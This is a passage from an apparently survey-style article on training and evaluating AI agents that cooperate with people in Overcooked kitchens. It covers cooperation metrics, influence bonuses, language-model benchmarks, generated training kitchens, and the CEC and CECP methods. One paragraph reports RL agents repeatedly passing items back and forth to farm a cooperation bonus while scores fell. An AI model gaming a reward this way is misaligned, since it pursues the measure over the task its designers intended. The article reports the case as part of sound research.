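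An agent that ignored the script and cooked alone should still have delivered some soup, so something else must explain the zeros. The steady supply of onions may have created an unfamiliar situation that stalled these agents, much as stray dishes stalled the 2019 ones. The result shows that these agents work badly with a partner who passes onions, but not that they failed to recognize an offer of help.

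### Help that the measure misses

Suppose a person carrying a soup in Coordination Ring meets the agent in a narrow passage, and the agent steps back to let them through. The agent has helped the person deliver the soup, but neither has handed the other an object, so the interaction isn't counted.

Adding a fact such as "this square is free" to the list would not make stepping aside count as a constructive interaction. Stepping aside would then supply something the person's next move needs, but a constructive interaction must also involve an object that ends up contributing to the goal, and a free square does not become part of a soup.

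The measure also doesn't count cases where an agent uses the other pot because the person has already started filling one. It may undercount teamwork in pairs where one cook fills the pot and the other serves, because the server needs the soup to be ready, which happens after a cooking period and not directly through the other cook's action.

A low count can therefore mean that two players ignored each other, or that they divided the kitchen sensibly and stayed out of each other's way. A high count can also mislead, because it includes handoffs that took longer than carrying the onion would have. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the main demand is avoiding collisions, Kang and colleagues' count of blocked moves would be a better measure.

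### Rewarding agents for helping

If agents can score without helping each other, training them only to score may never teach them to help. Biswas and colleagues therefore added a bonus for constructive interactions when training FCP, MEP and HSP agents. Over five million timesteps, the agents learned to interact constructively more often, and their scores stayed about the same. The experiment was preliminary and its evidence comes from training curves, so it doesn't show whether people would find the agents more helpful.

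A cruder bonus can lower scores. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) rewarded agents whenever one player put an item down and another picked it up shortly afterwards. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, the average score fell from 105 to 48. In some training runs, the agents kept exchanging items to collect the bonus. Biswas and colleagues' rule against passing an object back and forth should make this less rewarding.

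Sheng and Paleja's own method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), rewards an agent for making a useful response from its teammates more likely. At each timestep, the program identifies the action that would change the kitchen most, such as interacting with a nearby object. It then estimates the probability *p* that a teammate will take this action within the next four timesteps. The bonus for influencing that teammate is

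max(*p*(with the agent's action) − *p*(without it), 0),

where the second probability is a prediction from the situation alone, without knowing what the agent did. If passing an onion raises the chance of a follow-up from 0.2 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.5 before scaling. With several teammates, the program averages the bonuses.

Sheng and Paleja use this bonus, together with one for varied behavior, to train five teams. They also train a network to recognize which team the current game most resembles. If *p*ₘ is the network's probability for team *m*, and *S*ₘ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current game is

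*Q* = Σₘ *p*ₘ*S*ₘ.

The final agent earns a bonus when *Q* rises over ten timesteps. Suppose a game has a 70% resemblance to a team with a score of 0.2 and a 30% resemblance to one with a score of 1. Its quality, *Q*, is 0.44. If the percentages change to 40% and 60%, *Q* rises to 0.68, and the agent earns a bonus based on the 0.24 increase. It therefore learns to move the game towards the habits of stronger teams.

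### Teams of two and three with people

Sheng and Paleja tested the method in Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages because they wanted kitchens where players could not score highly with independent solo routines. Pipeline fits well, since players have to move onions through a chain of steps before any reach a pot. Asymmetric Advantages is a weaker choice. In simulated two-player games there, plain self-play agents had the highest average score, 801 points compared with 776 for IBTS.

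The human study had 30 participants. Ten played alone with an AI partner, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an AI as the third cook. Everyone played all three layouts with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA, and nobody was allowed to talk. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so the agents could not gain from faster reactions. People also had time to think, which probably made collisions easier to avoid than in a real-time game.

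The researchers report significant advantages for IBTS over both rivals in two of the six combinations of layout and team size:

- In Pipeline with one person, IBTS averaged 251 points, compared with 217 for MEP (*p* = .039) and 174 for GAMMA (*p* = .0039).
- In Forced Coordination with two people, IBTS averaged 479 points, compared with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA (*p* = .035 for both).

The scores appear to include points for intermediate steps, such as 3 for putting an onion in a pot, so dividing them by 20 would not give the number of soups.

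With only ten people or pairs per comparison, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. But the result against GAMMA in Pipeline was very consistent. If the test was two-sided, the corrected p-value of .0039 is the lowest possible for ten people, which means all ten scored higher with IBTS.

The amount of teamwork a kitchen requires did not alone explain the benefit. Forced Coordination also requires two players to make handoffs, yet IBTS had no significant advantage there with one person. Sheng and Paleja suggest that their method helps most when players must complete many steps before earning a reward, because the score alone then gives an agent little guidance.

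The three-player games also let people compare an AI partner with a human one in the same kitchen. People trusted the human teammate more, even though IBTS had improved the score in one layout.

### Language models that must ask for help

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two language-model agents on tasks that neither can finish alone. The agents work in separate areas, with different ingredients and equipment, and exchange items over a shared counter. Only one of them knows the recipe. As in OvercookedV2, one player needs information that the other has, but here the agents can explain it in ordinary language.

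The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. A task's level depends on the minimum number of actions that one agent must take to help the other. To judge each agent's work, the researchers wrote out the sequences of actions that would complete the task, then compared what the agent did with the closest sequence. The score for the match is

(1 + β²)*D* / (*m* + β²*n*),

where *m* is the length of the correct sequence, *n* is the number of actions the agent took, and *D* is the number that match in the right order. The weight β determines how much unnecessary actions lower the score. If β is 1 and an agent completes a six-step sequence in ten actions, it scores 12/16, or 0.75.

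A request for help counts as correct if the requested action would raise the other agent's score. Unlike Biswas and colleagues' measure, this one counts a useful request even though the agent making it hands nothing over.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 94% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest. The harder tasks also take more steps and leave more room for ordinary planning mistakes, so the need to cooperate doesn't explain the whole drop. In the published version, which tested 13 models, Sun and colleagues conclude that the models understood their goals well but were weak at starting cooperation and at adapting as the task went on, though newer models may do better.

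These results concern language models working with each other, which make requests in a fixed format and respond to each one. People may give vague instructions, change their minds, or find constant messages annoying. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024) tested communication with people more directly by having 16 participants play with four versions of a language-model partner. One version never spoke, while another gave instructions for every job. In the easiest kitchen, more than half the participants preferred the silent partner, although they scored lowest with it.

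### One model controlling both cooks

DuoCook, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, also includes kitchens where neither cook can finish alone, but a single AI model controls both cooks. The model sees a picture of the kitchen from above and chooses each cook's next job and where to do it. The game walks the cooks there and pauses while the model decides.

The benchmark has 20 kitchens. In three of them, the cooks can't leave their own areas and must pass ingredients or plates across counters. In the others, one cook could complete an order alone, although the pair may have to share equipment or work around moving floors.

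The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of all orders, but 58% (seven of twelve) in the three kitchens with compulsory handoffs. Each model played each kitchen only once with the standard settings, so the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that handoffs were the model's main difficulty. Reading the picture was probably part of the problem, since the five models tested named the wrong place or an impossible action in between 15% and 50% of their commands.

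Handing over an item is easier when the same model controls both cooks. The model chooses each cook's actions separately, but its input includes what the other cook is doing and where that cook is heading, so it never has to infer whether a stranger put down an onion to share it or to free their hands. Jiao and colleagues say that the benchmark does not test inference about an independently controlled partner, so a high score would be evidence of good planning but not of an ability to cooperate with a person.

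## Cooperating in kitchens never seen in training

Most Overcooked researchers train a separate agent for each layout and test it in that same layout. The partner is new, but the pots, dispensers and counters are where they were in training, so the agent can score well by memorizing positions. For example, it may learn to walk to the third square from the left and interact with whatever is there, which won't work if the pot is somewhere else.

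Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, showed that this practice can hide a failure to generalize. They trained FCP and E3T agents in single kitchens, then tested them with new partners in 100 kitchens the agents had never seen. Neither method earned a point in any of them. People who played with single-kitchen agents in a layout new to the agents also rated them the most frustrating partners in the study.

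Strouse and colleagues trained one FCP agent for all five original layouts but tested it only in those. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2019 that one agent should learn to play in arbitrary layouts, and two studies from 2021 took early steps in that direction.

### How the kitchen changes the team

In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) kept the agent the same and changed the kitchen to see whether the layout alone could alter how a team divides its work and how smoothly it plays.

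One program generates kitchens with a neural network trained on layouts that people designed. Many of these kitchens are unusable, for instance because they have no pot or a wall cuts off the onions. A second program therefore makes the fewest changes that let both players reach everything they need. A search algorithm then runs simulated games in the repaired layouts to find kitchens that produce different behavior. It keeps the best kitchen it finds for each combination of behaviors, such as one where the robot carries all the onions and the person delivers both soups.

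The robot in most of these games is a planner that guesses the person's current job from their movements. The search exposed a weakness in this planner. In one kitchen, the robot and a simulated person got stuck in a narrow corridor, and the rule for separating stuck players moved the person a step back towards the onion dispenser. The robot inferred from this step that the person wanted an onion. The person actually needed a dish, and the robot was blocking the way.

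Fontaine and colleagues then asked 27 people to play with the planner in 12 of the generated kitchens. In the kitchens chosen for uneven work, the two players differed more in the number of ingredients they handled (p < .001) and orders they delivered (p = .01), but not significantly in the number of plates they carried. In the kitchens chosen for high fluency, both players were active at the same time for more of the game (p < .001). The time players spent stuck did not differ, because people quickly gave way to the robot.

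The study shows that a layout can change teamwork a great deal, but because its 12 kitchens came from the extremes of the search, it doesn't show how much teamwork would differ between two ordinary kitchens. Its results still mean that a ranking of agents in five kitchens may depend on which five the researchers use.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels of Overcooked and three other games, then tested them on 100 new levels of each. In all four games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on the new ones. Their scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly, because an agent trained on thousands of levels can't specialize in one.

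They also varied the number of agents that trained together, from one to eight in Overcooked. They measured how much the agents in a group differed by placing them in the same situations and comparing the probabilities each agent gave to each action. The resulting measure, called expected action variation, is 0 if all the agents behave alike and 1 if they always choose differently. Larger groups were generally more varied, but variety was associated with better performance in only some of the games. The study did not test the agents with people.

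### Choosing which kitchens to practise in

A random kitchen may teach an agent very little. It may be too easy, too hard, or impossible. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm chooses or builds training levels to suit what the agent can currently do. It usually looks for levels with high regret,

Regret(*m*, π) = *V*ₘ(π*) − *V*ₘ(π),

where *V*ₘ(π) is the score that policy π earns in kitchen *m*, and π* is the best possible policy there. An impossible kitchen has zero regret because even the best policy scores nothing, and so does a kitchen that the agent has mastered. In practice nobody knows the best policy, so every method has to estimate regret.

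Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, tested this approach in Overcooked. Their generator places up to 15 walls, the two players, and one or two of each kind of item on an empty grid. It doesn't check whether anyone can make soup in the result. They compared four ways of choosing kitchens:

- Domain randomization places everything at random.
- Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) also starts with random kitchens, but it stores up to 4,000 of them and often returns to those with high estimated regret.
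- ACCEL edits stored kitchens by adding or removing walls and moving items.
- PAIRED trains a second neural network to design the kitchens. It estimates regret by comparing two agents that learn at the same time.

The table shows average scores when the agents played with copies of themselves. The second column covers the five original layouts, which none of the four methods used in training. The third covers layouts made mainly by mirroring, rotating and squeezing a simple square kitchen.

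| Training kitchens | Five original layouts | Transformed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

PAIRED did best, but its score of 13.1 points is less than one soup per episode. The last row shows that the same type of network can learn all five layouts when it practises in them, so the network was large enough. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible and many others required long, inefficient routes. The agents failed most often in kitchens with narrow corridors or large distances between items.

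Mirroring or rotating a kitchen changes only the directions in the best plan. Scores nevertheless varied widely across the transformed kitchens, so the agents were apparently still learning particular movements rather than a general way to cook.

The researchers then paired the agents with partners from an FCP population trained in the original layouts. For comparison, they also paired these partners with a player that acted at random.

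| Layout | Random player | PAIRED | Agent trained in all five layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 66 | 72 | 121 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7 | 46 | 126 |
| Coordination Ring | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Counter Circuit | 9 | 12 | 23 |

The PAIRED agent was much better than the random player only in Asymmetric Advantages. Most of its 72 points in Cramped Room probably came from the partner's work, since the random player got almost as many.

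The last column shows that an agent can also cooperate poorly in a kitchen it trained in. The agent trained in all five layouts scored 142 in Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, but only 23 with the FCP partners. Some of those partners were half-trained or worse, which accounts for part of the drop.

### Practising where the score is lowest

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* excludes impossible kitchens by adding a layout to its set of 6,000 only if the players can reach every item. Its method also chooses a partner along with each kitchen, because a partner that is easy to work with in one layout may be difficult in another.

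The partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent. For each partner μ, the program keeps a list *B*(μ) of up to 1,000 kitchens where the pair scored lowest. It gives priority to the partner with the worst result on its list,

arg min_μ min_{*m* ∈ *B*(μ)} *J*ₘ(π, μ),

where *J*ₘ(π, μ) is the expected return of agent π with partner μ in kitchen *m*. It then draws one of that partner's kitchens, favoring those with low scores. As the agent improves, the lists fill with harder kitchens.

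The 2025 paper argues that the team's score is a better guide than regret when both players share a reward. Chaudhary and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for choosing partners, because the lowest score can come from a partner that just stands in a corner. Differences in how each team applied its rule help reconcile the two results. Checking the layouts removes impossible kitchens, so a low score is more likely to mean that the agent has something to learn. The regret-based methods that the 2025 paper tested against also used only a rough estimate of regret, based on errors in the agent's predictions of its own reward, so their poor results may reflect that estimate more than the idea of regret. The paper acknowledges that its own rule can still choose pairings that are too difficult to learn from.

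The tests used five new layouts, ranging from separate work areas to tight spaces where players easily collide. When paired with a human proxy, the method outscored domain randomization, PLR, and MAESTRO (which uses regret to choose kitchens and partners together) in all five. With 20 students, it scored highest in every layout except the hardest. The students also ranked its agent as the most collaborative and their favorite overall, but had no clear favorite in the hardest layout.

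This is direct evidence that choosing kitchens and partners carefully can help people in a layout the agent has never seen. However, the study did not include FCP or other methods that train partners separately. Its partners were all earlier versions of one agent, and the paper lists their lack of varied strategies as a limitation.

### Cross-Environment Cooperation

Jha and colleagues train with no partner population at all. In Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), one agent practises with copies of itself, but the kitchen changes from episode to episode. The generator works as follows:

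1. It picks one of the five original layouts at random and removes the players and all the items, leaving only walls and floor.
2. It places an onion pile, a dish pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that a player can reach. It then adds a second set of items on the remaining walls.
3. It puts the two players on random floor squares. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, it puts them on opposite sides of the dividing wall.
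4. It rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees about half the time, and surrounds it with extra wall so that every kitchen fills a grid of 9 by 9 squares.
5. It discards the kitchen and starts again if all the items are in the same positions as in a test layout.

The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

*J*_CEC(π) = E[ *J*ₘ(π, π) ], with kitchen *m* drawn from the generator.

Unlike state augmentation, which varied the starting point within a single kitchen, CEC needs no games between different agents.

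#### Scores with other agents and people

Jha and colleagues trained every method for three billion timesteps, over seven times as long as Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained theirs. In cross-play, CEC averaged higher across the five original layouts than self-play, FCP or E3T, which had all trained in those layouts. It also led by a wide margin in the 100 other kitchens.

Training CEC for another 100 million timesteps on one of the original layouts made it better there but worse in the 100 other kitchens, where this specialized version, CEC-Finetune, averaged only 42 points.

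In the human study, 80 people from Prolific played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher with them than FCP did (p < .001) but lower than E3T. Participants' ratings favored CEC, which they described as the most adaptive, most consistent and least frustrating partner. CEC-Finetune's average rating over seven questions was significantly higher than FCP's and E3T's (p < .01 for each).

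CEC also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people even when this lowered the score, while E3T focused on the score. That would explain why people preferred CEC despite its lower score. The collision counts would be easier to interpret if we knew how much each agent moved, since an agent that moves less has fewer chances to collide.

#### Do varied kitchens teach general norms?

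The researchers argue, as Carroll and colleagues suggested earlier, that training in many kitchens teaches more general ways of cooperating, which they call norms. For example, letting a partner pass is useful in almost any kitchen, so training across many kitchens encourages it.

They illustrate the argument with a small game in which two players must step onto different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with partners that learned the reverse. CEC moves the players and the squares every episode. In a test arrangement they had never seen, CEC agents scored 0.93 with new partners, close to the 0.955 that the researchers calculate for an ideal agent.

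The argument is weakened by results from a harder version of the task, in which the players could succeed on either two green squares or two pink ones and so had four solutions instead of two. CEC's score with new partners fell to 0.40, which was still better than population-based training (0.25) and ordinary self-play (0.08), but the agents had not learned how to settle on the same solution from training in varied surroundings.

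The evidence from Overcooked is also mixed. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents followed a fixed route and used at most one pot, while CEC agents moved around more of the kitchen and spent time near both pots. This suggests that CEC agents are more flexible, but the flexibility could come from a norm of cooperation or from broader experience of where objects can be. The low collision rate is better evidence for a norm, although the study didn't test whether avoiding collisions caused the higher scores or ratings.

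### Cross-Environment Co-Play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies the partner as well as the kitchen. The paper first uses a foraging game to show why CEC alone may not be enough. The game has two goals, and its two players earn a reward only if both stay on the same one.

CEC agents handled new goal positions well with familiar partners. With new partners in new positions, they scored about half as much as CECP. A rule such as "choose the upper goal" would explain this kind of failure, because it works wherever the goals are but fails with a partner that always chooses the lower one.

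The researchers also found conventions among CEC agents in Overcooked. When they placed several agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, each holding an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

CECP uses these differences to train a better partner. In the first stage, the researchers train six agents separately with the CEC method and, as in FCP, save each at an early, middle and late point. In the second stage, a new agent, the cooperator, practises with these 18 frozen partners in generated kitchens. If μ is a partner drawn from this population, the cooperator maximizes

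*J*_CECP(π) = E[ *J*ₘ(π, μ) ],

where the average covers both kitchens and partners.

Jha and colleagues tried varying both partners and kitchens by adding E3T's random partner actions to CEC. The average score across the five original layouts fell from 131 points to 28. They suggested that learning from noisy partners in changing kitchens takes a larger network and more training.

#### Predicting the next state

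CECP also trains the cooperator to predict what the kitchen will look like one timestep later. The cooperator's network condenses everything it has observed so far into a list of numbers, *z*ₜ. One part of the network uses *z*ₜ to choose an action *a*ₜ, and another part uses *z*ₜ and *a*ₜ to predict the next state *s*ₜ₊₁. The prediction loss is

*L*_pred = E[ −log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

and the full objective is

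*J*_CECP(π) − λ *L*_pred,

where λ sets how much prediction counts. A wrong prediction lowers the objective even if it costs no soup.

The next state depends on both players' actions. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, an accurate prediction must show one more onion there. The cooperator can predict this only if *z*ₜ contains some information about what the partner is likely to do.

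Removing the prediction loss lowered cross-play scores throughout training. A simple classifier could use *z*ₜ to tell whether a partner came from an early, middle or late point in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. It could not do this with the corresponding numbers in a CEC agent. When the partners were people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their reported experience with *Overcooked*.

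In one situation from Coordination Ring, the cooperator holds an onion, the top pot contains two onions, and the right pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the cooperator usually uses the right pot, which is closer, as if it expects the partner to add the last onion. With a weaker partner, it more often goes to the top pot and completes a soup itself.

The cooperator also predicted people's movements more accurately than chance. This is weaker evidence, because people stand still so often that always predicting "stay" might also beat chance.

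#### Results with agents and people

In cross-play, CECP had the highest average across the five original layouts and across 100 other kitchens. In the study with 73 people, it significantly outscored FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC, and PACE (a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner) in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating, and less often in their way than the other methods.

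These results support combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but the comparison left out E3T, which had outscored CEC when paired with people in the same two layouts. The study therefore doesn't show that CECP is better than the strongest earlier agent.

CECP also used much more training than CEC. Its six partner agents and the cooperator each trained for three billion timesteps, for a total of 21 billion. Jha and colleagues reported that CEC was still improving after three billion. A longer CEC run would show how much of CECP's lead comes from the extra training, although the foraging result suggests that more self-play alone would not remove every convention.

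### How new the test kitchens were

Both CEC and CECP use the original layouts as "held-out" tests, but their generator builds every training kitchen with the walls of one of those layouts. It discards a kitchen only if the items are placed exactly as in a test layout. An agent tested on Coordination Ring has therefore already practised in the same loop, with the items in other places.

The same generator produced the 100 additional kitchens, so they also use these five floor plans. About 40% of the training kitchens had the same walls as Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, the two layouts people played in.

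| Study | Source of the generated kitchens | Where people played |
|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and colleagues | Network trained on human designs, followed by repairs | 12 generated kitchens |
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues | Random, edited or network-designed layouts | No human study |
| *Automatic Curriculum Design* | Random layouts, checked for access to every item | Five new layouts |
| Jha and colleagues | Walls of the five original layouts | Two original layouts |
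| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | Walls of the five original layouts | Two original layouts |

Agents trained in one kitchen scored nothing when the items moved, so coping with new positions is a useful advance. The original layouts also differ from the training kitchens in more than item positions. For example, Cramped Room has only one pot, while every generated kitchen has at least two. But the results don't show that the agents can cope with an unfamiliar floor plan.

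Ruhdorfer and colleagues make a similar criticism of CEC. They retrained its agents and tested them in their 32 transformed layouts, where the agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in every 43 episodes. They call the analysis preliminary, and differences between the two setups could partly explain the low score, but it is still far below the 131 points that CEC averaged in the original layouts.

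The human study in *Automatic Curriculum Design* comes closer to testing people and agents in a new kitchen, since its training layouts don't reuse the walls of the original five. A similar test for CECP would use kitchens with new walls as well as new item positions, and include E3T and the curriculum agent in the comparison.
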